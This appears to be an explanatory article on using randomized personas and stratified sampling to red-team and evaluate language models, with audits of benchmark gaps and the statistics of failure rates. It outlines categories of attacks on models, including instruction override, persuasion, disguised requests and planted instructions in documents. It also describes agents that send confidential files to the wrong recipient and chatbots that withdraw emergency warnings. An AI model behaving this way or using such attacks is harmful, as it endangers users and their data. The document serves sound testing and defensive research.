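# Randomized personas for broad coverage in language model red teaming and evaluation

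## Test cases, personas and coverage: the basic ideas

People test language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly by sending them messages and checking the replies. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. The evaluator writes twenty prompts, sends them and finds nothing alarming in the replies. All twenty are in the clear, complete English of an educated adult, because that is how the evaluator writes. The test gives some evidence about how the chatbot answers patients who write that way, but none about how it answers a frightened man who types three misspelled words or a grandmother who mixes Hindi and English. Another two hundred prompts in the same style would not change that.

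Those patients are in a *blind spot*, a region of possible use that a test suite has little or no chance of reaching. If a suite missed the grandmother only by chance, it will probably include her once it grows, but if she is in its blind spot, it will miss her at any size.

One remedy is to choose the simulated patient at random instead of leaving the choice to the evaluator. In *randomized persona construction*, a random number generator picks the patient's characteristics and situation from an *attribute table*, which lists attributes (age, command of English, reason for writing) and the permitted values of each. The questions are whether random draws expose failures that hand-picked and model-written tests miss, and what a tester may then conclude about users who never appeared in any test.

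### The parts of a test

A *persona* is a description of a simulated user or attacker, with details such as age, job, beliefs, goal and manner of speaking. A *context* is the situation in which the persona interacts with the model: the task, the setting, the tools the model can use, the stakes, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Usage varies, and the US standards agency NIST (2025), in the glossary to a pilot evaluation of AI applications, counts users as part of the context.

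Keeping the persona separate from the test case makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the patient and the illness both change from one medical test to the next, nobody can tell which of them caused it. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots on WhatsApp, puts lasting traits such as communication style in the persona, and the situation that brings the user to the chatbot in a separate scenario. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) applies a stricter separation in its health test, which pairs each of 200 medical cases with five personas and a neutral condition. The patient's symptoms and history stay the same, so only the way the patient communicates changes.

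The line between persona and scenario is not always clear. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a user simulator that raises a persona's frustration, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.25 when the scenario is a disputed payment. That frustration is evidently a fact about both the person and the dispute.

The chatbot under test is the *target model*. Because there can be thousands of transcripts, too many for people to read, a second model, the *judge model*, usually decides whether a response or a whole conversation contains a failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial attempts that the judge scores as having produced a harmful response, so three out of twenty gives 15%. A *failure mode* is a distinct kind of bad behavior, not a single instance of it. Mittal and colleagues name one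 "de-escalation risk", in which a chatbot recognizes an emergency and then withdraws its warning because the user plays down the symptoms without adding any new medical facts. Fifty failures of this kind still count as one failure mode, so a test can have a high attack success rate and find very few failure modes.

### Three goals that need different tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *red teaming* as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, often by looking for inputs that induce undesirable behavior. Its glossary uses *evaluation* more broadly, for almost any systematic assessment of a model. In the narrower sense that matters for sampling, an evaluation estimates how often failures occur.

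Long before chatbots, software engineers distinguished debug testing, which searches for faults, from acceptance testing, which assesses the quality of the finished product. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which concerns self-driving cars, the key difference is whether the test cases come from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of use occurs in practice. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists three reasons for debug testers to ignore that profile: software should be correct in every setting, a precise profile is often unavailable, and a system that must be highly reliable needs its rare bugs found too. But a count of bugs supports no claim about reliability, which depends on how often users trigger them, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language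 models* (2026) points out.

Testing with personas can have three goals, and some notation shows how much they differ. Let x be a combination of persona and context, f(x) the chance that the target model fails with it, and w(x) the share of real use that resembles x.

*Finding a failure at least once* requires only one x where f(x) is large enough for the failure to show up, however rare x is among real users. The tester can therefore follow hunches and focus on areas where the model looks weak.

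*Estimating the rate among real users* means estimating the sum of w(x) · f(x) over all combinations. Here w(x) matters as much as f(x), and hunting distorts the estimate because it concentrates tests where failures are likely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring a model's behavior in use from its behavior in tests. The relevant one here is that the test inputs must represent the inputs the model will receive after release. The other two are a large enough sample and some reason to think that a pass reflects more than familiarity with the particular test items.

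*Showing that no important region was skipped* requires a list of regions and at least one test in each, so the result describes the tests rather than the model and involves neither f nor w. A suite can test every region on its list and find no failures, or find hundreds of failures in one region and skip the rest.

Testers of aircraft and robots make much the same distinction. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, which looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. In the survey, a search can end either when it finds a counterexample or when it has sufficiently covered the space of possible scenarios. Those scenarios consist of physical disturbances over time, whereas the scenarios for a chatbot include everything a person might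 say and every reason for saying it. Developers cannot anticipate all of that, and any list of regions to cover reflects the choices of whoever wrote it.

People often confuse these goals because they use one number, the attack success rate, for all of them. Red teaming used to yield qualitative findings, but testers increasingly use it to produce rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat such a rate as an estimate and ask testers to define what it estimates by specifying which responses count as harmful, which distribution of harmful requests the test prompts represent, and under what conditions the attacks take place. Without these details, a 15% success rate on twenty prompts describes only those prompts.

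### Where personas come from

An expert can write the personas. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) wrote four by hand for *PersonaTeaming*, a method that rewrites attack prompts from the viewpoint of a persona. Two were skilled attackers, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. Mittal and colleagues had the local staff who run each chatbot compare the personas with samples of earlier conversations, and revised the personas until the staff found them representative. Using experts brings in more knowledge of actual users than any other approach, but experts write few personas, and only those that occur to them.

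A model can also write personas freely. Deng and colleagues automated this by having a model propose a persona to suit a given prompt. A judge model then scores the new persona and the current one for suitability, and the new one replaces the current one if it scores at least as high. Such a procedure can supply any number of personas, but nobody can state the probability that it will ever propose a particular one, such as a deaf retired farmer. If that persona doesn't appear, the tester can't tell whether the procedure rarely proposes it or never would.

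Testers can also sample from an existing dataset. *PersonaEval* (2026) combines 336 profiles from four collections and, for each application under test, keeps the 50 whose text most resembles a short description of that application. This approximates recruiting suitable users, but it tends to exclude unexpected users, whose profiles by definition do not resemble the description.

A random number generator can also compose personas from a table of attributes. Khedar and colleagues publish their full table. It lists probabilities for the values of six demographic attributes (for command of English: native 50%, fluent 30%, intermediate 15%, basic 5%), and the generator draws each attribute independently. The attributes have four to six values each, which gives 11,520 possible combinations, each with a known probability. The chance of drawing a user who is over 65, has basic English and is in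 a rush is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 4,000.

The same system shows how many of its designers' choices a random procedure can hide. The designers wrote eight named profiles, each with starting values for twelve behavioral traits, such as patience and digital literacy. The generator takes the values from one profile and adds a little noise, usually less than 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "tech-savvy" profile sets digital literacy at 0.95 and knowledge of the subject at 0.85, and the noise will almost never bring either below 0.35, the threshold for "low". A user who is good with computers but knows nothing about the subject therefore appears only if someone wrote a profile for that user.

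### One persona, step by step

In the medical chatbot example, a small table has five attributes, three for the persona and two for the context. The levels of English come from Khedar and colleagues. The attitudes are the five personalities that *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives to simulated patients to test chatbots that explain hospital discharge plans.

| Attribute | Part of | Permitted values | Drawn |
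|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Persona | 18–34, 35–59, 60–74, 75 or over | 60–74 |
| English | Persona | native, fluent, intermediate, basic | basic |
| Attitude | Persona | neutral, anxious, distrustful, conscientious, minimizing | minimizing |
| Task | Context | understand a symptom, combine two medicines, dose a child, decide whether to go to hospital | combine two medicines |
| Setting | Context | clinic website by day, messaging app at night, hospital ward before discharge | messaging app at night |

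The table has 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 960 combinations. Since the options within each row were equally likely, this one had a 1 in 960 chance of being drawn. An evaluator writing from habit might never have thought of it.

The draw involves no judgment, but the steps around it do. Somebody chose the table's rows and included none for deafness, pregnancy or writing on behalf of a relative, so no number of draws will produce them. Somebody also decided that every value should be equally likely. And if the evaluator discards combinations that look odd, the personas again depend on personal judgment about what kinds of people exist.

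Next, a template or a model turns the five values into a description of a 67-year-old man who knows little English, writes short messages with spelling mistakes, plays down his symptoms, and wants to know at eleven at night whether he can take ibuprofen with his warfarin. The spelling mistakes and the two drugs were not among the values drawn; they were added at this step. The choice of drugs determines whether the test involves any danger, because ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding, while many other pairs are harmless. Khedar and colleagues attach a hand-written phrase to each value, so that low assertiveness becomes "Passive, apologetic, asks permission, hesitant". They acknowledge that their phrases are English-centric and follow Western norms. Setting the user's country to India changes the payment methods but not the user's manners.

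A model then plays the persona in a conversation with the target model. The habits of the model playing the persona also affect how the persona behaves, and they can cause *persona collapse*, in which different personas behave nearly alike.

Finally, the judge model grades the conversation. Suppose the chatbot replied that one tablet is probably fine but that he should ask a pharmacist in the morning. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the judge's human-written instructions and how the judge applies them. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from an ideal "oracle", which would apply the intended standard without error but isn't available to testers.

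### Support coverage and density matching

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims in choosing personas. *Support coverage* means including every kind of possible user, even rare ones, while *density matching* means reproducing how common each kind is. They argue that density matching suits work on the average user but is a poor basis for stress tests, because critical failures often come from outliers, and a population that mirrors reality contains very few of them.

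A hypothetical example illustrates the conflict. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users have basic English, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations with them and in 1% of all others. The true failure rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.95%. If twenty personas are drawn at random to match the real population, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none will have basic English, which would leave the group with the serious problem untested. A stress test that gives this group half of the conversations would be very unlikely to miss the problem, but its raw failure rate would be about 10.5%, more than five times the true rate.

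So a stress test needs support coverage, while a rate estimate needs density matching. The same data can serve both, because weighting each group in the stress test by its real share, 5% and 95%, gives an expected result of 1.95% again. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a population covering the full support can be re-sampled to match any target density. If a group never appeared in the sample, however, no weighting can recover it.

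The conversion works only if each group has enough conversations to measure its own failure rate and the groups are the ones that matter. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that the true range of human attitudes is unknown, and they measure coverage only along axes fixed in advance. The real shares must also come from outside the test. A stress test can show an operator that the chatbot fails patients who have basic English and play down their symptoms, but the operator cannot tell how often this happens in real use without knowing how many such patients there are.

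## What audits of existing test suites find missing

An auditor can check evaluators' tests for gaps by listing what could go wrong, then working out which of those problems the published tests address and which have no tests at all. Several research groups have done this, mostly for *benchmarks*, which are public test sets that let different people compare models on the same cases.

### A map of attacks

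In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack on language models from 932 research papers in a security database. They included only attacks that work while the target model is in use, not those that corrupt its training. The papers mentioned attacks 6,366 times, often under different names (one attack had 29), and merging the duplicates left 2,521. The team sorted these into a tree of categories that ends in 507 specific attack types. The papers supplied examples for 401 of these types, and the team added the other 106 from the wider security literature and from reasoning about what an attacker might try.

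Each leaf then went into a grid of four rows and six columns. The rows show the attacker's aim: to obtain harmful text (safety bypass), misuse the model's tools (hijacking), extract private information (exfiltration), or make the service slow, costly or useless (service disruption). The columns show the defense the attack gets around. Instructional attacks override the model's standing instructions, persuasion targets its safety training through deception and social pressure, and obfuscation disguises a request so that filters miss it. Cross-modal attacks arrive as images or audio. Indirect injection plants instructions in documents or web pages the model reads, and attacks on model internals interfere with its computation.

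The team placed each benchmark on the grid by reading its documentation, matching each attack method to a leaf, and looking up the leaf's cell. A benchmark fully covered a cell if it had five or more methods there or a dedicated set of tests, and partially covered it if it had one to four methods. The numbers below are leaves per cell, and an asterisk marks a cell that at least one benchmark tests.

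| Attacker's aim | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, a large collection of requests for harmful content, accounts for the four asterisks in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test *agents* (models that act through tools such as email), cover the same two cells under indirect injection. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells. None of the six covers the service disruption row or the model internals column. Companies may test these areas privately, so the result applies only to public benchmarks.

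### Why the same benchmarks cover 25% or 80%

HarmBench covers six of the 24 cells, or 25%, but those six hold 409 of the 507 leaves, so its coverage by leaves is about 80%. The figures differ because researchers have published mostly on safety bypass, which has 74% of all leaves and is also where HarmBench's tests are. Each new type of safety-bypass jailbreak published adds a leaf to a covered cell, which raises the leaf figure even if nobody writes a new test. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells. They argue that service disruption has few leaves because few people study it, and that this doesn't make it less dangerous.

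Counting cells gives the same weight to a cell with 125 known attack types as to each of the five cells with none. Two benchmarks already test one of those five, exfiltration by indirect injection. The 80% figure is also generous, because it counts every leaf in a cell as covered once a benchmark tests anything there, so HarmBench's 18 attack methods count as covering 364 leaves. Without the two cells that HarmBench covers only partially, the figures drop to 17% of cells and 55% of leaves. Neither count accounts for how often an attack happens or how much harm it does, so neither measures the share of risk that the benchmarks cover. The empty row and column are a more reliable finding, since they stay empty under any weighting.

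There is evidence that models fail on attacks that existing test suites leave out. One published service disruption attack makes reasoning models generate up to 46 times as much text while still answering correctly, so a judge model that reads only the answers would not detect it. On AdvBench's harmful requests, an attack that suppresses refusal words inside the model, which no benchmark tests, succeeded 96% of the time. An attack that the benchmarks do test, which appends machine-optimized strings to the requests, succeeded 69% of the time.

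The grid also has a gap, because the extraction instructions directed Gemini to skip any failure that an adversary had not triggered deliberately. The man asking about ibuprofen and warfarin is not an adversary, so the grid has no cell for bad advice to him.

### Unsafe actions without an attacker

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for failures that mostly start with an ordinary request. Their system, SafeAudit, gives a model the descriptions of an agent's tools and asks it for 25 failure patterns. Each pattern has a user's goal, a sequence of tool calls and the step where things go wrong. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward the quarterly financial results to the "billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends confidential documents to whichever is listed first.

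A model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete test cases, for a total of 500 per environment (email, travel booking and so on). It varies the user's role and business context, such as a startup's finance chief running payroll or a nonprofit's treasurer paying out grants. It also varies how much authority the user hands over, from a hurried request to an explicit waiver of any confirmation. The model generates the roles itself rather than drawing them at random from a table.

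Chen and colleagues converted an existing benchmark into rules to find out which new cases went beyond it. For each benchmark case, a model wrote a rule that would have prevented the failure, and the team reduced these to 7 to 20 rules per environment. They added the rules to the agent's instructions and ran the new cases. If the agent still acted unsafely, they counted the case as not covered by the benchmark.

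Their headline result is that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviors. That figure is a share of the generated test cases, and several cases can show the same behavior. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% across twelve environments drawn from three benchmarks. It was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations of environment and model in the main experiment. In a later run with stronger models, the share for GPT-5 was between 6.6% and 13.4%.

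For the email environment of one benchmark, the uncovered share was 9.8% with GPT-5 and 45% with Qwen3-32B, so the measure depends on how well an agent generalizes from rules as well as on what the benchmark left out. The generator also deliberately sought failures. It was instructed to discard patterns that simple rules would block and to word requests as if someone had already done the checking. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail in everyday use.

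SafeAudit still worked as a search for failures. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases showed a pattern absent from the benchmark. A model that simply listed failures, with the same budget of 500 cases, usually found fewer uncovered cases. With GPT-4o-mini in the health environment, 20.2% of its cases were uncovered, compared with 69.6% for SafeAudit. The study doesn't show how much the varied users contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not run a version that kept the user's role fixed. The gain may come entirely from listing sequences of tool calls.

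### What the people who build tests leave out

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students, only three came from industry, and all had a background in computer science. The interviewers concluded that practitioners neglect the context of use, the type of interaction, and the specific user.

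Participants often wrote scenarios with no particular setting and chose datasets because they were large, available or accepted by other researchers. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single messages and replies. Most assessed risk for people in general and seldom asked "risk for whom", so they did not consider the risks specific to teenagers or older adults.

Anyone who builds on an existing dataset inherits its creators' choices about what to include, and therefore its omissions. One participant considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy. Another team, building a test about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Automated auditing tools that start from hand-written seeds likewise inherit the omissions in those seeds.

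The sample is small and provides little evidence about company red teams. Interviews can also reveal what testers skip, but not how models behave in the cases they skip. That requires experiments, and some exist for each of the three omissions. SafeAudit provides evidence on context. For interaction type, *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) found that models were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English than after one. In other languages, conversations exposed up to 195% more vulnerabilities than single English messages did, but this comparison combines the effects of language and length. Most test data could not have shown the language effect, because 113 of the 144 safety datasets in a survey cited by *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) were exclusively in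 English.

For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected advice on health and money from three leading models. A judge model scored each response twice, once for a generic user and once for a specific person described by professionals in health care and finance. When that person was highly vulnerable, the score for the same response fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") out of 7. A gap remained even when the question included as many as five facts about the user. The team did not validate the judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. If the effect holds, varying the personas is not enough on its own, because a judge that never sees the persona will miss failures that the persona exposed.

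### Gaps depend on the auditor's list

An empty cell is good evidence of a gap, because anyone can reread the benchmarks and confirm it. But auditors can find gaps only in the categories they list. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sorted 40 benchmarks into ten risk categories. Every category had at least three benchmarks devoted to it except robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves equally safely in situations that differ only superficially. Their audit could not find the gap in service disruption that Iyer and colleagues found, because their list has no such category, and Iyer and colleagues' grid has none for inconsistent behavior.

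Audits that used other lists of risks found other gaps. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) compared earlier benchmarks with 314 risks taken from regulations and company policies, and found that the risks they missed included automated decision-making. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used the risks named in the European Union's code of practice for AI, and assigned 88.2% of benchmark questions to harmful manipulation and 0.4% to loss of control. The first figure is so high almost entirely because the study counted questions about hallucination and bias as manipulation. A coverage score against a taxonomy is therefore partly circular, since it depends on how someone drew the categories.

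The more serious limitation for personas is that neither the 24-cell grid nor the ten risk categories records who the user is. A benchmark would score the same on both even if every simulated user were an educated adult writing clear English. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviewed 210 benchmarks, recommends that benchmark authors document their known blind spots, which is sensible but doesn't help with blind spots they haven't thought of.

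### Which gaps more varied users could fill

The gaps differ in what it would take to fill them.

| Gap | What a test needs | Would randomized personas and contexts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Users' age, health, money and vulnerability | Varied personas, and a judge that sees them | Yes |
| Languages and mixtures of languages | Those languages in the attribute table, and a simulator and judge that handle them | Yes |
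| Consistency across similar situations | The same task with different personas | Yes |
| Long conversations | A simulated user that replies over several turns | Yes, with that setup |
| Ambiguous data in an agent's tools | A working environment with realistic traps | Through the context only |
| Instructions planted in documents or images | Prepared files | Through the context only |
| Slow or costly responses | Records of time, text length and cost | Not without new measurements |
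| Attacks on model internals | Access to the model, or specialized probes | No |

The 18 untested cells of the attack grid can be sorted the same way. A simulated attacker could reach six of them just by typing messages, and those six contain 37 leaves. In these cells, the attacker uses instructions, persuasion or disguised wording to misuse an agent's tools or extract private data. The attribute table would have to list those aims and techniques, and the context would have to give the agent tools and private data. Three more cells need planted documents, images or audio.

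The other nine cells make up the service disruption row and the model internals column. A persona could send a message that traps a model in very long reasoning, but the test would record a correct answer and a pass unless someone also measured the time and cost. Iyer and colleagues say that testing model internals requires access to the inside of the model, but by their own count only six of the 507 attack types strictly require the model's weights or hardware. Other attacks in that column, such as working out whether a certain text was in the training data, need specialized probing, and changing the persona would not help.

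Filling some gaps requires more expert judges. A practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed pointed out that only professionals can assess whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Without such experts, a tester who used a thousand personas to request these instructions would still not know which answers were dangerous.

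## What random and stratified sampling can guarantee

When testers draw personas at random from an attribute table, they know the probability of each draw. They can therefore calculate how likely a test suite is to expose a failure that occurs at a given rate, and how common failures could still be if the suite exposes none. An audit can show that a suite contains no patients with basic English, but not how likely the suite was to miss them.

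### How many draws it takes to see a failure

Suppose each test draws a persona and context at random, and the target model fails in a share p of such tests. One test passes with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a failure with p = 1%, 100 tests give a 63% chance and 300 tests a 95% chance.

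The value of p depends on how often the generator produces a persona that can trigger the failure, and on how often the model then fails. The 67-year-old asking about ibuprofen and warfarin had a 1 in 960 chance of being drawn. If the chatbot always failed with that combination of attributes and never with any other, a tester would need about 2,900 draws for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If it failed half the time with that combination, the tester would need about 5,750.

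The same formula also gives an upper bound on p after n tests without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this *rule of three* in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, but only for n above 30. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. After 20, the exact formula gives 13.9%, so a model that fails one time in ten could still pass all 20.

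Strong claims require very large samples. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, calculated that it takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million.

Both calculations apply only to the distribution that produced the draws. A thousand tests without a failure, all with personas who write fluent English, put the failure rate for such personas below 0.3%, but the rate for people with basic English could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the table makes four levels of English equally likely, the bound describes a population in which a quarter of users have basic English, whatever the share among the chatbot's actual users.

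### Dividing users into groups before drawing

A tester who knows the real shares of different kinds of user doesn't have to leave each group's number of tests to chance. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the population into non-overlapping groups, or *strata*, and draws a separate random sample from each. If group h makes up a share W_h of users and a share r_h of its n_h tests fail, the estimate of the overall failure rate is

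r = Σ W_h · r_h.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use this estimator in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* to measure a model's accuracy from a limited number of human checks. They define the groups by the model's stated confidence, and point out that the confidence scores need not be accurate. The estimate is right on average as long as sampling within each group is random and the group sizes are correct, so badly chosen groups only make it less precise.

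The precision depends on the variance. If p_h is the true failure rate in group h, the variance of the estimate is

Σ W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h,

and its square root is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The tester can only control the n_h, and there are three common ways to set them. Proportional allocation gives each group its share of the tests, and equal allocation gives every group the same number. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes n_h proportional to W_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)). This minimizes the variance by concentrating tests on groups that are large or whose results vary most.

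In the following example, four groups of users have an overall failure rate of 0.53%, and the tester can afford 1,000 tests.

| Share of users | Failure rate | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 700 tests | 250 tests | 414 tests |
| 20% | 0.5% | 200 tests | 250 tests | 264 tests |
| 8% | 2% | 80 tests | 250 tests | 210 tests |
| 2% | 10% | 20 tests | 250 tests | 112 tests |
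| Standard error (percentage points) | | 0.225 | 0.184 | 0.169 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 tests has a standard error of 0.230 points. Simple random sampling would need about 1,850 tests to match the standard error of Neyman allocation. Even the best of these designs has a standard error about a third of the rate it estimates.

Proportional allocation barely improves on simple random sampling when failures are rare. Its variance is never larger, a textbook result that *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates, but the gain depends on how far the groups' failure rates lie from the overall rate. It removes only the random variation in how many people from each group enter the sample, while most of the noise comes from whether the sample includes the few failures within each group.

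Proportional allocation also gives the smallest group only 20 tests, although this group has 38% of the failures and 2% of the users. There is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that none of the 20 tests fails. The group's estimated failure rate would then be zero, and so would its estimated variance, because the usual variance formula uses the observed rate. As a result, the estimated overall rate would probably be too low and its standard error too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, warns against standard intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

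Equal allocation does well in this example because the small groups fail most often. If all four groups failed at the same rate of 0.53%, the standard error of equal allocation would rise to 0.336 points, while that of proportional allocation would stay at 0.230. Choi and colleagues found a similar loss on real data when they estimated the accuracy of GPT-5.5 on a large multiple-choice test from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional and 2.41 with Neyman. The model's confidence scores were very uneven, so equal allocation used many of the checks on tiny groups. Equal allocation may still be preferable for estimating a separate failure rate for each group. In the four-group example, it cuts the standard error for the smallest group from 6.7 points to 1.9.

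Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. *TS-Neyman* (2026) addresses this by starting with a few tests per group and allocating the rest as results come in. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used a cheaper, smaller model as a guide. They asked it each question ten times, sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers disagreed, and used the level of disagreement to allocate tests of a larger model. On one benchmark, their average squared error was 83.7% of that of simple random sampling, compared with 82.8% for true Neyman allocation and about 91% for equal and proportional allocation. The method works only if the same questions are hard for both models, which is plausible for exam questions but less certain for failures that depend on who is asking.

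### The debate over partition testing and random testing

Software engineers long argued about whether to divide a program's inputs into classes before testing. In *partition testing*, the tester divides the possible inputs this way and tries at least one from each class, whereas *random testing* draws from all inputs without regard to class. They usually compared the two methods by the chance of finding at least one failure rather than the accuracy of an estimated failure rate.

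In a 1984 simulation by Duran and Ntafos, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests, one for each of 25 classes. Most people had expected partition testing to do much better, since it uses knowledge about the program and random testing uses almost none. As Hamlet and Taylor describe the setup, each class had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise failed less than 4.9% of the time. Such clear-cut classes ought to favor partition testing.

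Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they reran the simulations with many other settings. Partition testing was always more effective, but random testing was at least 80% as effective in every variation of the original model. Making the classes more uniform, so that the inputs in a class nearly all passed or nearly all failed, barely changed the results. Partition testing had a larger advantage when random inputs seldom hit the faulty classes, with random testing as little as 77% as effective.

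Hamlet and Taylor also simulated 24 such rarely hit classes alongside one common class. At low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each rare class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. If that chance was only 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. They concluded that dividing the inputs helps when the tester already suspects where the failures are. For persona tests, this suggests that splitting users by command of English will help if the model handles poor English badly, but that splitting them by an attribute unrelated to its failures will help very little.

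*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) used mathematical analysis instead of simulation to work out what makes partition testing better or worse. The four user groups above illustrate both outcomes. Suppose the tester has 100 tests and the model fails with only one group.

| Where the model fails | Random | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group only, 10% of the time | 18% | 19% | 93% |
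| Largest group only, 1% of the time | 50% | 51% | 22% |

The percentages are the chances of seeing at least one failure. Equal allocation works very well when a small group has the problem, because it gives that group 25 tests instead of about two. When the largest group has the problem, equal allocation does much worse than sampling without groups, because it gives that group 45 fewer tests.

Proportional allocation slightly beats random testing in both rows, and Chen and Yu (1994) proved that it never does worse. Weyuker and Jeng had already shown this for classes of equal size with equal numbers of tests. The general result holds because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. Under proportional allocation, the chance that every test passes is the product of the terms (1 − p_h)^(n·W_h), which is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates raised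 to the power n. Under random testing, it is the weighted arithmetic mean raised to the same power, so proportional allocation is never more likely to miss every failure.

Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation offers this guarantee for every program, according to Chen, Tse and Yu's (2001) review of the debate, *Proportional sampling strategy*. Any other allocation gives some group less than its share of the tests, and all the failures might be in that group.

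The guarantee is weak, however. A 19% chance of finding a serious problem is hardly better than 18%, and Chen, Tse and Yu call the strategy conservative and suited to a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are. The gains are larger when the division is very fine. They cite an experiment on published programs with planted errors, which divided the inputs into as many equal parts as there were tests and drew one test from each. This improved on random testing by 7.5% on average and by 27% at best.

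Exact proportions are often impossible, because a group with 0.2% of the users would get a fifth of a test out of 100. For these cases, the review describes a simple procedure that gives every group one test and then adds the remaining tests one at a time, always to the group with the fewest tests relative to its size. This is a reasonable default for a persona suite when the designer doesn't suspect any particular group, since it at least includes every group. A designer who does suspect certain groups should give them extra tests and correct for the extra tests when estimating the overall rate.

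Duran and Ntafos also argued that random testing saves effort because nobody has to divide the inputs into classes. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much analysis a systematic method can involve before random testing becomes more efficient. This argument matters less for personas, because anyone with an attribute table has already done most of the work of dividing the users, and running and judging a conversation takes the same effort under random or stratified sampling.

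### Reweighting a broad sample to the real users

A tester can reweight any broad sample to estimate the failure rate among real users, as with the stress test that gave half its conversations to people with basic English. Let q(x) be the probability that the table produces the combination x of persona and context, and let w(x) again be the share of real use that resembles x. The tester counts each failure as w(x)/q(x) failures, then divides the total by the number of tests. On average the result is Σ q(x) · [w(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ w(x) · f(x), which is the failure rate among real users. This works only if q(x) is above zero for every kind of user with whom the model can fail.

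Unequal weights usually reduce precision. If a table produces the four groups equally often, a conversation with the largest group has a weight of 0.70/0.25, or 2.8, and one with the smallest has a weight of 0.08. When failure rates don't depend on group, the effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the average squared weight, so 1,000 tests are about as precise as 466 from a representative sample. When the model fails mostly with the oversampled groups, as in the worked example, the broad sample is more precise than a representative one of the same size.

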